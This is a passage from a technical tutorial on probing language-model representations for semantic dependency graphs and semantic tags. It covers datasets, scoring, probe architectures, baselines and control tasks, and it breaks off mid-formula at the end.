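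PSD also separates arguments from modifiers. A verb's arguments are the participants its meaning requires, while modifiers add circumstances such as time, place or manner. In 2015, PSD added the suffix "-arg" to argument labels, which probably explains part of the rise from 68 labels to 91. In Belinkov and colleagues' graph of the sentence about Obama, "receives" has edges labelled ACT-arg and PAT-arg to the two politicians, while the edge to the location is labelled LOC.

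The suffix gives PSD labels a coarse and a fine level, much like the classes and tags of semantic tagging. The coarse level shows only whether a word is an argument, and the fine level shows which role it has. If the right answer is ADDR-arg, a probe that predicts PAT-arg is right at the coarse level but wrong at the fine one, and a probe that predicts LOC is wrong at both. Some labels fit neither coarse group, such as CONJ.m, which marks the members of a list like "cotton, soybeans and rice". Experimenters who report coarse scores therefore have to say how they handled such labels.

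### The shared tasks

The data and the usual measures come from shared tasks, which are competitions where teams train on the same data and submit output for the same hidden test sentences. SemEval, a series of such competitions on computing meaning, held one on semantic dependency parsing in 2014 and another in 2015. SemEval described the second as a re-run with some extensions.

| | 2014 | 2015 |
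|---|---|---|
| English training sentences | 34,004 | 35,657 |
| Newspaper test sentences | 1,348 | 1,410 |
| Test sentences from other sources | none | 1,849 |
| Systems submitted | 9 | 6 |

The 2015 task also added Chinese data for PAS and Czech data for PSD. Its additional English test sentences come from the Brown Corpus, a collection of many kinds of American writing, and serve as the out-of-domain test because the training text is all from the *Wall Street Journal*. Later researchers usually split the 2015 training data into 33,964 sentences for training and 1,692 for development. The standard release, *SDP 2016* (2016) from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), contains the data, the scoring tools and the output of the competing systems.

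Each line of a file describes one word, giving the word's own details followed by one column for each predicate in the sentence. An entry in a column gives the word's role for that predicate. In the DM file for "Ms. Haag plays Elianti", the line for "Haag" has "compound" in the column for "Ms." and ARG1 in the column for "plays". Anyone building a labelling probe can read the linked pairs directly from these columns.

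The organisers kept only sentences that had an analysis in all three schemes. Of the 43,746 original sentences, DeepBank had no analysis for about 11% and the Enju Treebank had none for a little over 4%. If the missing sentences are mostly ones a grammar could not handle, the test is somewhat easier than ordinary newspaper text. The competitors also received high-quality part-of-speech tags and dictionary forms with the test sentences, which a parser working from raw text would not have.

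The CoNLL conference ran two broader competitions on meaning representations. The 2019 competition included DM and PSD among its five kinds of graph, but not PAS. The winning system reached a labelled F1 of 92.5 on DM, according to Wu and colleagues. In 2020 the organisers replaced DM and PSD with richer graphs, including one kind from the Parallel Meaning Bank, whose nodes need not correspond to single words. These graphs are less suitable for probing because a probe needs a vector for each node, and a model produces vectors only for pieces of text. The 2015 data therefore remain the usual choice for probing.

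### From edges to a score

Suppose that the reference graphs contain $g$ edges, that a parser predicts $p$ edges, and that $c$ of these are correct. Precision is the share of predicted edges that are correct, recall is the share of reference edges that the parser found, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{c}{p}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{g}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{p+g}$$

For labelled F1, an edge counts as correct only if both words, the direction and the label are right. Unlabelled F1 ignores the label. The official scorer also counts each top node as an edge from an artificial root to that node. Exact match is the percentage of sentences whose whole graph is correct, and it also has labelled and unlabelled versions.

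In DM, "John wants to eat" has four edges on this count: the three listed earlier and one from the root to "wants". Suppose parser A finds every edge except the one from "eat" to "John". Parser B finds all four but labels the edge from "eat" to "John" ARG2 instead of ARG1.

| | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted edges | 3 | 4 |
| Correct with label | 3 | 3 |
| Labelled precision | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
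| Labelled recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Labelled F1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled F1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Labelled exact match | no | no |
| Unlabelled exact match | no | yes |

Parser A scores 0.86 without the one edge that distinguishes the graph from a syntax tree. A parser can therefore get a respectable F1 while missing the relations that motivated the task, and detecting this requires scoring those edges separately. Parser B links John to the eating but gives the edge the wrong label, and its labelled F1 is lower than A's. A wrong label lowers F1 more than a missing edge does because it reduces both precision and recall.

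Both SemEval reports mistakenly describe F1 as the geometric mean of precision and recall. The Peking team's 2015 parser had a precision of 90.93 and a recall of 87.32 on DM. Its published F1 is 89.09, which is the harmonic mean given by the formula above. The geometric mean would be 89.11.

In 2015 the organisers added two measures that score units larger than a single edge but smaller than a whole sentence. The first, complete predications, counts a verb as correct only if the parser gets all its core arguments right, so parser A gets "wants" right and "eat" wrong. In PSD only edges with the "-arg" suffix count as core arguments, while in DM and PAS all outgoing edges do. The second, semantic frames, also requires the right sense of the verb. Both measures are much stricter than F1. The Peking parser had a labelled F1 of 91.3 on PAS but scored only 79.1 on complete predications.

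Exact match, the percentage of graphs a parser gets entirely right, is stricter still. Wu and colleagues trained a DM parser as a ceiling for a probe of the language model RoBERTa. Its labelled F1 was 94.2, but its exact match was only 48.5%. A test sentence has about 18 edges on average, counting the top node. If each edge independently had a 94.2% chance of being right, about a third of such sentences would have entirely correct graphs. The actual share is higher partly because sentences vary in length, and probably also because errors cluster in difficult sentences.

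### How well trained parsers do

Scores have risen a lot since the competitions, mainly because parsers can now start from pretrained language models. The table gives labelled F1 on the newspaper test and then on the Brown test.

| Parser | DM | PAS | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking, 2015 | 89.1 / 81.8 | 91.3 / 87.2 | 75.7 / 73.3 |
| Recurrent network, 2017 | 89.4 / 84.5 | 92.2 / 88.3 | 77.6 / 75.3 |
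| ACE, 2020 | 95.6 / 92.6 | 95.8 / 94.6 | 83.8 / 83.4 |
| Biaffine parser, 2025 | 95.5 / 92.9 | 96.1 / 95.0 | 86.8 / 87.0 |

The 2017 parser is Peng and colleagues' basic model, without their later additions. ACE, from *Automated Concatenation of Embeddings for Structured Prediction* (2020), searches for the combination of pretrained vectors that gives the best parser. The last row comes from *Hierarchical Bracketing Encodings Work for Dependency Graphs* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025). A biaffine parser computes a score for every ordered pair of words from their two vectors, and uses these scores to choose which pairs to link and how to label them.

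DM scores have barely improved since 2020. The best newspaper score on PAS is 96.6, from the 2022 parser with additional training on syntax trees. The scores in the table are also on the high side for an ordinary parser. *Auxiliary Tasks to Boost Biaffine Semantic Dependency Parsing* (2024) reports averages over nine training runs with BERT, and its best averages on the newspaper test are 94.2 for DM, 94.3 for PAS and 81.2 for PSD.

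The apparent jump on PSD in 2025 is probably not progress. Ezquerro and colleagues also tested several parsers that treat the task as tagging, built on the pretrained model XLNet. On DM and PAS, these score about as well as the XLNet parser in the ACE paper, which reached 94.2 and 94.8. On PSD, they score between 85.3 and 86.2, while the earlier parser scored 82.7. Because the advantage appears only on PSD, it suggests a difference in the data. An earlier PSD score of 86.8, listed in the ACE paper, came from data that another team had prepared with a different script. For now, 83.8 is the safer ceiling for a probe trained on the usual version of PSD.

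For DM on the Brown test, the 2025 labelled F1 (92.92) is slightly higher than the unlabelled F1 (92.82). This is impossible if both scores count the same edges, because every edge that is correct with its label is also correct without it. The scorer or the table must therefore contain an error.

PSD has the lowest scores in every row of the table. *Schema-Free Dependency Parsing via Sequence Generation* attributes this to the large number of labels, and the newer results support that explanation. The main tagging parser of Ezquerro and colleagues has an unlabelled F1 of 92.5 on PSD, not far below its 95.1 on DM. Requiring correct labels lowers its score by about 7 points on PSD, but by less than 1 on DM or PAS. Once a trained parser has found a link in DM or PAS, it nearly always labels it correctly. A labelling probe on those two schemes therefore leaves out most of the difficulty of parsing,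 whereas on PSD the labels themselves are hard to predict.

The choice of measure can also change which system ranks highest. On the newspaper sentences in DM, the biaffine parser has a higher labelled F1 than the tagging parser (95.5 against 94.5), but the tagging parser gets more graphs entirely right (53.1% against 47.0%).

The gap between scores on newspaper text and the Brown Corpus has narrowed. On DM, the Peking parser scored more than 7 points lower on Brown, while the 2025 parser scores about 2.5 points lower. Brown sentences are shorter, averaging 17 words against nearly 23 in the newspaper text, so the comparison probably understates the effect of unfamiliar text.

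### One newspaper

All the English training data for DM, PAS and PSD come from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the three schemes annotate the same sentences. Success on all three therefore shows that a result holds under different annotations of the same articles, but doesn't replicate it on new text. The Czech training data don't solve this problem, because they are translations of those articles. The only other English test sentences come from the Brown Corpus, and a probe trained on the newspaper should at least be tested on those too.

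Recent work still uses text from the *Wall Street Journal*. In *GiLT*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train language models that build a dependency graph as they generate text, using all three schemes. They needed more annotated text than the SemEval data offer, so they ran the ACE parser on a larger collection from the same newspaper. Their training graphs are therefore silver data and contain any mistakes ACE made.

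## Building the probe

A frozen model's score on a set of labels depends partly on how the experimenter builds the probe. The experimenter first chooses which of the model's representations to give the probe as input.

### Words in pieces

Most models store vectors for a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments, and split any other word into pieces. In an example from Belinkov and colleagues, "shooting" becomes "sho" and "oting". The model computes a vector for each piece at every layer, but the annotation has only one label for the whole word, so the experimenter has to choose one piece's vector or combine the vectors.

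Belinkov's group compared the last piece's vector with the average over all of a word's pieces, using tags for grammatical form such as case and number. The last piece did better in all three languages tested, scoring 78.5% against 76.3% in German. Their encoder read each sentence in both directions, and "last" meant the final piece for the forward reading and the first piece for the backward one, so each half of the vector was taken just after the network had read the whole word. In a transformer that reads only from left to right, only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word.

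The first piece of a word is usually a poor choice. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine methods in nine languages. With a multilingual version of BERT, a probe for the case of Finnish nouns scored 33.0% from the first piece and 90.7% from the last, where Finnish case endings appear. The choice matters less in English because the model splits only about 14% of English words, and part-of-speech accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 96.0% with every method. But a probe for English verb forms scored 83.7% from the first piece and 91.2% from the last. Semantic tags such as ENS and EPS also depend on verb endings, so the choice matters for semantic tagging even in English.

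The gap in scores between the first and last piece of a word is widest in the lower layers. An experimenter who used the first piece could therefore see scores rise from layer to layer and wrongly conclude that the model computes tense only in later layers, even though the last piece encoded it from the first layers. Scoring split and unsplit words separately would reveal the mistake.

Averaging is still common, for example in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026). *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) criticises averaging for giving every piece the same weight, however informative it is, and describes a method that learns the weights. But learned weights make the probe larger. In experiments by Ács and colleagues, they raised the number of trained parameters from about 40,000 to 77,000, and for grammatical form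 they usually gave the last piece the most weight anyway. For English semantic tags, the last piece and the average are both reasonable, and running both takes little extra work.

The pieces also have to line up with the annotated words. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "don't", which a treebank divides into "do" and "n't" but one model's software divides into three. Every later word in the sentence is then one position off, which the paper corrects by matching the two versions character by character. An experimenter who skips this step trains the probe on the wrong words' vectors. The layer 0 score then falls far below the most-frequent-tag baseline, which a probe at layer 0 normally comes close to.

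### One layer, all layers or a mix

Only a probe on a single layer gives any evidence about where in the network the information is. Other probes use several layers at once. Belinkov's group, for example, also trained probes on all the layers joined end to end. Their encoder had four layers, each with 500 numbers per word for each reading direction, so a word's joined vector had 4,000 numbers.

Tenney's group used a learned mix. If $h_\ell$ is a word's vector at layer $\ell$, the probe receives

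$$e = \gamma \sum_{\ell} s_\ell h_\ell$$

where training sets the weights $s_\ell$ and the scale $\gamma$ along with the rest of the probe. The mix is no longer than a single layer's vector. If a linear probe then multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$We = \sum_\ell (\gamma s_\ell W)\,h_\ell$$

A linear probe on the mix is equivalent to a linear probe on the joined layers whose weights for every layer are multiples of the same matrix. A probe on the joined layers can therefore do everything a probe on the mix can, and can also take tense from one layer and entity type from another, but it needs many more weights. BERT-base has 12 layers plus layer 0, with 768 numbers in each, so a probe for 66 tags needs about 659,000 weights on the joined layers and about 51,000 on the mix.

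If the joined layers beat every single layer, the reason may be that the information is spread across layers or only that the probe is bigger. A mix includes layer 0, so a good score may owe little to context, and only a separate probe on layer 0 can show how much context adds. Using only the top layer is riskier than either, because it can make a deep model look less informative than it is. Tenney's group found that a mix scored one to three points higher on average than the top layer joined to layer 0, and they attributed the gap to useful information in the middle layers.

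Anyone who reports the best single layer should choose it on development data, because the highest of 13 or 25 test scores is likely to be partly luck.

### Four forms of the task

| Form | What the probe receives | What it predicts | What it gets for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | one word's vector | a semantic tag | the word to be tagged |
| Labelling a link | two vectors, governing word first | the label | the existence and direction of the link |
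| Detecting a link | two vectors, in a proposed order | linked or not | a short list of candidates |
| Parsing | the vectors of all the words | every link and its label | the division into words |

Labelling gives the probe the most information, because the input already shows which words are linked and which one governs the other. The probe never has to reject "Netanyahu" and "Obama" as a pair, for example. The words alone are often enough to predict the label, since a link from a verb to "yesterday" is almost certainly one of time. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, call the labelling of syntactic links "toyish" for this reason and recommend parsing whole sentences. When the words alone are enough to predict most labels, a labelling probe scores well even at layer 0 and gains little from higher layers.

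In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues split the problem into two tasks, both using the DM graphs from the 2015 competition. "Arc classification" is the labelling task, and "arc prediction" is deciding whether a first word governs a second. For arc prediction, they made one false link from each real link by keeping the dependent word and replacing its governor with a random word from the same sentence that does not govern it. In "Ms. Haag plays Elianti", the real link from "plays" to "Elianti" might yield the false link from "Ms." to "Elianti".

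This makes the data balanced, so guessing scores 50%. In real sentences most pairs of words are unlinked, so 90% accuracy on arc prediction does not mean that a probe could recover 90% of a graph. An average DM test sentence has about 23 words, which gives 506 ordered pairs, and only about 17 of them are linked. Suppose a probe is right about 90% of linked pairs and 90% of unlinked ones. Applied to every pair in the sentence, it would find about 15 of the 17 links and add about 49 false ones, for an F1 of roughly 0.38. A stricter threshold would remove some of the false links, but also some of the real ones.

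The false links also leave gaps in the training data. A word with no governor, such as "to" in "John wants to eat", never appears in the second position, so the probe has no examples of words that should stay unattached. Few pairs test direction either. For example, "plays" has no governor in the sentence about Ms. Haag, so the reversed pair, with "Haag" governing "plays", cannot occur. If "John" has two governors in a graph, the random draw has to exclude both, or some of the "false" links will be true.

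A probe can also beat guessing by detecting only nearness, because linked words tend to be close together, while a random word may be anywhere in the sentence. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, avoid this problem in short artificial texts, with sentences such as "The pilot follows the teacher". They end each text with a list of everyone mentioned, in a fixed order, and probe the vectors of the names in the list. Nearness in the list is then unrelated to who follows whom. With ordinary sentences, the experimenter can at least match false links to real ones by distance, or report scores by distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that syntactic probes become less accurate as the words get further apart. An overall average tends to hide this because it consists mostly of short links.

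Parsing avoids the problem of choosing false links because the probe has to judge every pair of words. Wu and colleagues believed they were the first to use the parsing of full semantic graphs as a probe. Their probe judges each possible DM link separately and accepts every one that passes, since a semantic graph need not be a tree. For syntax, they used an algorithm that finds the best complete tree. Because this algorithm gives every word exactly one governor, it can correct some of the probe's individual errors. The semantic probe had no such correction, so any comparison of the two has to allow for this difference.

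### The classifier

The simplest probe is linear. For a word's vector $h$ and a tag $t$,

$$p(t \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_t = \frac{\exp(w_t \cdot h + b_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(w_{t'} \cdot h + b_{t'})}$$

Each tag has its own row of weights $w_t$, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest score. Linear probes are still standard. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses them to recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the vector of its final full stop.

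To label a link, Belinkov's group joined the two words' vectors and applied the same formula:

$$p(r \mid h_i, h_j) = \text{softmax}(U[h_i; h_j] + c)_r$$

Their tagging probe had 264,000 weights (4,000 inputs × 66 tags), and their labelling probe had 696,000 (8,000 inputs × 87 labels). Each probe also had a small constant for each tag or label. That is a lot of weights for a "simple" classifier, which is the reason for testing separately how much a probe can memorise.

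A linear probe on joined vectors can label links but is unsuited to finding them. Its score for a link from word $i$ to word $j$ is a sum of two independent parts, $s_{ij} = a \cdot h_i + b \cdot h_j + c$. Take "Dogs chase cats while mice eat cheese". Whatever the weights are,

$$s(\text{chase}, \text{cats}) + s(\text{eat}, \text{cheese}) = s(\text{chase}, \text{cheese}) + s(\text{eat}, \text{cats})$$

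If the probe gives both true links a positive score, it must also give at least one false link a positive score. The probe can learn that "chase" is a likely governor and "cats" a likely dependent, but not that the two are linked. It could therefore produce a poor result even when the vectors encode the links well.

The remedy is to let the two vectors interact. Liu and colleagues add a third block to the input, the product of the two vectors number by number. Parsers usually go further and use a bilinear score:

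$$s_{ij} = h_i^\top A h_j + a \cdot h_i + b \cdot h_j + c$$

The matrix $A$ has a weight for every pair of numbers, one from each vector. Liu's product corresponds to a matrix with weights only on its diagonal. A full matrix can also give different results for "plays" and "Haag" than for "Haag" and "plays", while Liu's product is the same in either order. The probe can then predict the label using a second set of matrices, one for each label.

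Wu's group built their probe from a parser of this kind by freezing the language model and removing the parser's own hidden layers. They call the result a linear model with limited capacity. It is linear in each vector separately, but it isn't necessarily small. With vectors of 768 numbers, one full matrix has about 590,000 weights, and one for each of DM's 59 labels would total nearly 35 million. The complete parser's hidden layers shorten the vectors to 128 numbers before labelling, which reduces the total to just under a million.

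Other designs limit the matrix instead. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* follows an older method for syntax trees, which multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result as the distance between the words:

$$d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Here $B$ has only 64 rows. The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so it can show that they are linked but not which one governs the other. Diego-Simón and colleagues also use the direction of the difference between the words' vectors, which reverses when the words swap places, to identify the type of relation.

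A multilayer probe has a hidden layer between the vectors and the labels, so it can find patterns that a linear probe can't. Belinkov's group preferred linear probes because a stronger classifier tends to raise all the scores without changing which representation scores best. But if a linear probe fails, a stronger one can help show why. Liu's group compared a linear probe with two larger ones of about equal size. One had a hidden layer, and the other was a small recurrent network that also used the surrounding words' vectors. On detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the hidden-layer probe 47.5 and the recurrent network 48.9, so the information was mostly in the word's own vector, but not in a form that a linear probe could extract. On naming the phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. Using the other words' vectors helped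 much more on this task, which suggests that part of the information was missing from the word's own vector. The recurrent probe is useful only for diagnosis, because its score reflects the vectors of the whole sentence rather than of one word.

Training settings can also distort a score. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Liu's group trained their probes with a rate of 0.001, while Wu's group used 0.00002 for both the probe and the fully trained parser they compared it with, and did no tuning. That rate is normal for adjusting a pretrained model but low for training a classifier from scratch, so part of the gap they measured could come from an undertrained probe. A learning curve that is still rising when training stops would be a sign of undertraining.

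### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues designed one probe to fit many tasks. Their "edge probing" treats each annotation as a label on one or two spans, which are stretches of neighbouring words. Tagging uses one span and a relation uses two. The probe works as follows:

1. It shortens each vector to 256 numbers with a learned matrix. The two spans have separate matrices, so the probe can look for different things in a predicate and in its argument.
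2. It combines the vectors inside each span into one, as a weighted average with learned weights.
3. It joins the two results and passes them through a small network with a hidden layer.
4. It gives every label its own probability between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors. Spans also suit semantic tagging, because "United States" can be one span with one tag. The hidden layer lets the probe model interactions between the two spans, which the linear probe on joined vectors could not do.

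In the last step, the probe gives each label an independent probability, so it can assign several labels or none, and the experimenter can examine each label separately. A softmax would force the probe to assign exactly one label. With independent probabilities, the score is an F1 over labels, which is not comparable with the accuracy of a softmax probe. It is not comparable with a parser's F1 either, because edge probing is a labelling task in which the experimenter supplies the spans, including where an argument such as "strawberry ice cream" begins and ends.

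### Training and test sentences

For PSD labels, Belinkov's group trained their probe on 12,000 English sentences and tested it on 9,692. The 2015 competition had only 3,259 English test sentences, so the group must have split the data themselves, and their scores are not directly comparable with published parser results, even on the same scheme.

The larger worry is that most words in a test set also occur in the training set, so a probe can learn that "dog" is CON without finding anything general about concepts. Ács's group ruled this out in their tests of grammatical form by letting no target word appear in both sets. Diego-Simón's group measured the effect of reusing names. All their test texts described new situations, but the main test drew its names from the same pool of 13 as the training set. When they switched to 13 new names, scores stayed well above chance but fell much further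 than when they reworded the relations, so the probe had evidently learned something about the particular names.

Using different words for training and testing works for semantic tags such as CON, PER or EPS, which cover thousands of words, but not for the tags of "every", "no" or "any", which cover too few words to divide. For those, it is better to keep each word in both sets, include all its readings in the training set, and score only the ambiguous cases. For links, the equivalent is to hold out pairs of words, so that a probe tested on "receives" and "Obama" has been trained on each word but never on the two together. If the score drops sharply on new pairs, the probe was relying on memorized combinations.

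## Setting baselines, ceilings and controls

A probe's accuracy depends on the words and the labels as well as on the vectors, so it means little without something to compare it with. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) probed for grammatical attributes such as tense in Latin. Their probe's accuracy averaged slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value of each attribute would also have averaged 65%. By their other measure, in bits, the probe had extracted roughly no information.

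### Baselines from the words alone

In their first study with semantic tags, Belinkov and colleagues reported several other scores alongside the probe's. The probe's scores here are averages over translation systems for five target languages.

| | Semantic tags | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 82.0% | 91.95% |
| Probe at layer 0 | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| Probe at layer 4, the top layer | 88.2% | 91.9% |
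| Network trained to tag | 91.4% | 95.6% |

The raw scores suggest that the translation systems encode parts of speech better than semantic tags. The baseline in the first row reverses that impression. It gives each word its commonest tag in the training data, and gives unseen words the commonest tag overall. For semantic tags, the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes, and the share of the distance to the trained network that it covers, are

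$$\frac{88.2-82.0}{100-82.0}\approx 0.34 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{88.2-82.0}{91.4-82.0}\approx 0.66$$

For parts of speech, both shares are zero. Earlier studies reported that translation systems beat a baseline on parts of speech, but their baseline gave every word in the language the same tag.

Layer 0 is also a baseline, and it leads to a different conclusion. The top-layer probe removes 35% of the layer 0 errors on semantic tags and 33% on parts of speech, so context helps about equally with both. The two baselines differ because the word list comes from the labelled text itself, while the layer 0 vectors come from a system trained on United Nations documents, which has no separate vectors for many names and other rare words. The part-of-speech sentences are from the *Wall Street Journal*, so unfamiliar words are probably common there. Reporting both baselines takes little work. The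 most-frequent-tag baseline shows whether the vectors are any better than a labelled word list, and layer 0 shows what the network adds to its own word vectors.

Even the word-list baseline varies between papers. Bjerva and colleagues reported 84.6% on the silver test data, not 82.0%, and Belinkov's group reported 84.2% in 2019. Different treatment of unseen words might explain the gap. With a baseline of 84.6%, the probe removes only 23% of the errors. An experimenter should therefore compute the baseline on the same files as the probe rather than copy it from another paper.

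For links between words, the choice of baseline matters more. In their 2019 study, Belinkov and colleagues gave each pair of words its most common label in the training data or, if the pair was new, the most common label for the dependent word alone. They describe this procedure for syntactic links and presumably used it for semantic ones too. On PSD labels, it scores 57.3% for English and 63.1% for Czech, against 81.5% and 87.8% for the probe. (The text beside the table gives 80% and 85% for the probe.) This gap of 24 points is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline treats every word as unrelated to every other. A probe at layer 0 can do much better without any context, because similar words have similar vectors. After learning the label for "receives" and "Obama", it can predict the label for "welcomes" and another politician. A layer 0 probe is therefore the more demanding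 baseline for links.

### Choosing a ceiling

The 91.4% in the table comes from a network with the same general design as the translation systems, trained to turn a sequence of words into a sequence of tags. Belinkov and colleagues call it an upper bound, but their own probe exceeded it with encoders that read in both directions, averaging 91.9% at the top layer and reaching 92% to 93% for some models. The translation encoders behind the table read only from left to right. They cover two thirds of the distance from the baseline to 91.4%, but less than half of the distance to the 95.15% that Bjerva and colleagues' best tagger scored on the silver data.

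A score above the ceiling is possible because the probe and the trained network differ in more than one way. Belinkov and colleagues later made a closer comparison for parts of speech. They trained a network to tag them, froze it, and trained the same linear probe on its vectors. For English, the word-list baseline was 90.1%. The probe scored 95.8% on the translation system's vectors and 96.0% on the tagger's, while the complete tagger scored 97.7%. Nearly all of the gap between the translation probe and the complete tagger therefore came from using a simple probe with less training data, rather than from training the network to translate. They could not make this comparison for semantic tags because no semantic tagger was freely available to label the translation data, so they used the published 95.2% as the ceiling.

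### Untrained networks and copying networks

Every layer above layer 0 mixes in information from neighbouring words, even if its weights are random. A probe on a higher layer may therefore outperform one on layer 0 just because of this mixing. The usual check is to train the probe on an untrained network's representations of the same sentences.

Belinkov and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on syntactic links but not on semantic ones. In the untrained networks, the score rose from layer 0 to layer 1 and then dropped sharply, while in the trained networks it rose with every layer.

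In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) compared ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above layer 0, with a version that kept layer 0 but had random weights above it. One of their tasks was semantic role labelling, in which the probe receives a predicate and one of its arguments and predicts the argument's role.

| | Semantic roles | Parts of speech |
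|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Layer 1, random weights | 84.4% | 95.7% |
| Layer 1, trained | 91.9% | 97.8% |

A model with random weights achieves about two thirds of the trained model's improvement over layer 0 on parts of speech, but less than a third on semantic roles. This comparison is better evidence than the 91.9% alone that training matters for predicate-argument structure. It also confirms how high a labelling probe can score from the words without context.

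To test whether the kind of training matters, Belinkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder, which had the same design as the translation systems but was trained to reproduce the English sentence it had just read. An untrained network can't be used for this test because it has learned nothing. They measured the autoencoder's output with BLEU, a standard score for translations that counts how many short sequences of words in the output also occur in a reference text, penalises outputs that are too short, and runs from 0 to 100. The translation systems scored between 32.1 and 49.1, while the autoencoder scored 96.6, which means it copied almost perfectly.

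Yet a probe for semantic tags scored only 82.1% at the autoencoder's top layer, level with the word-list baseline and about six points below the translation systems. On parts of speech it scored 86.9%, lower than at the autoencoder's own layer 0. Together, the sentence's vectors contained nearly everything needed to reproduce it, but the probe could not get the tags from a single word's vector. This makes sense because copying "herself" does not require working out whether it is reflexive or emphatic.

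Belinkov and colleagues compared translation only with copying, and concluded that learning to translate is important for useful representations. But Li and colleagues found that BERT's vectors also work well for semantic tagging, and BERT learned by predicting missing words, not by translating. A safer conclusion is that the training task has to make context useful.

### Control tasks and selectivity

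A different worry concerns the probe. With enough weights, it might memorise a label for every word and need nothing from the vector except the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task keeps the sentences and vectors but gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For semantic tagging, "dog" might always be EPS and "herself" always GPE. Neither meaning nor context helps to predict these labels, so the probe can only recognise each word and remember its label. The probe's selectivity is then

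$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Suppose probe A labels 88 of 100 words correctly with real tags and 50 with control tags, while probe B gets 89 and 85. Their selectivities are 38 and 4. Probe B is more accurate, but much of its accuracy could come from memorization.

Hewitt and Liang found just this pattern when they probed ELMo's layer 1 for parts of speech:

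| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only a tenth of a point but gave the probe much more capacity to memorise. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowered accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity. Dropout, the most popular remedy, switches off random parts of the probe during training, but it did little to raise selectivity for part-of-speech tagging.

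They also built a control for finding syntactic links, in which each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer and default settings learned these arbitrary rules slightly better than real syntax (93.0% against 92.3%).

The first translation study used a probe with a hidden layer of 500 units and dropout, which is close to the least selective design in these tests. The study's main semantic result still holds, because the probe had the same capacity to memorise words at layer 0, where it scored 81.8%, so memorisation cannot explain why it scored over six points higher at layer 4.

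Control tasks remain common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as a standard check, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tags, since a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb. The survey also takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. This inference is too strong, because a probe can be selective just by being bad at memorising, and it may detect a property closely related to the intended one, such as part of speech instead of semantic tag.

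Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against choosing probes for their selectivity. A control task has no ambiguous words, so its ideal solution is a lookup table, and the selective probes are the ones that memorise badly. But memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. They also dispute an example from Hewitt and Liang, in which a probe with a large hidden layer often tagged names like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, and a linear probe did so less. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining clues in a way that misrepresented the model. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it should mislead less.

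*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its method, which uses prompts to get labels from a language model, scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper's objection seems right, because the vectors contain word identity, and if it is easier to read from one model's vectors, control accuracy rises with no change to the probe.

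Selectivity therefore works better as a warning about a particular probe than as a score to maximise. A control can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it. An equivalent control for semantic tagging would shuffle the real tags among occurrences of the same word. "Herself" would keep its proportions of REF and EMP, but the tags would no longer match the sentences, so any advantage of the real tags would have to come from context.

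### Description length

Accuracy measures a probe's final performance but not how hard that performance was to achieve. Voita and Titov measure both by treating the probe as a means of compression. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, she can send a short message.

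In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends the labels in $S$ blocks. The first block contains $n_1$ labels. Write $h_j$ and $z_j$ for the vector and label of word $j$, and $q_i$ for a probe trained on blocks 1 to $i$. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

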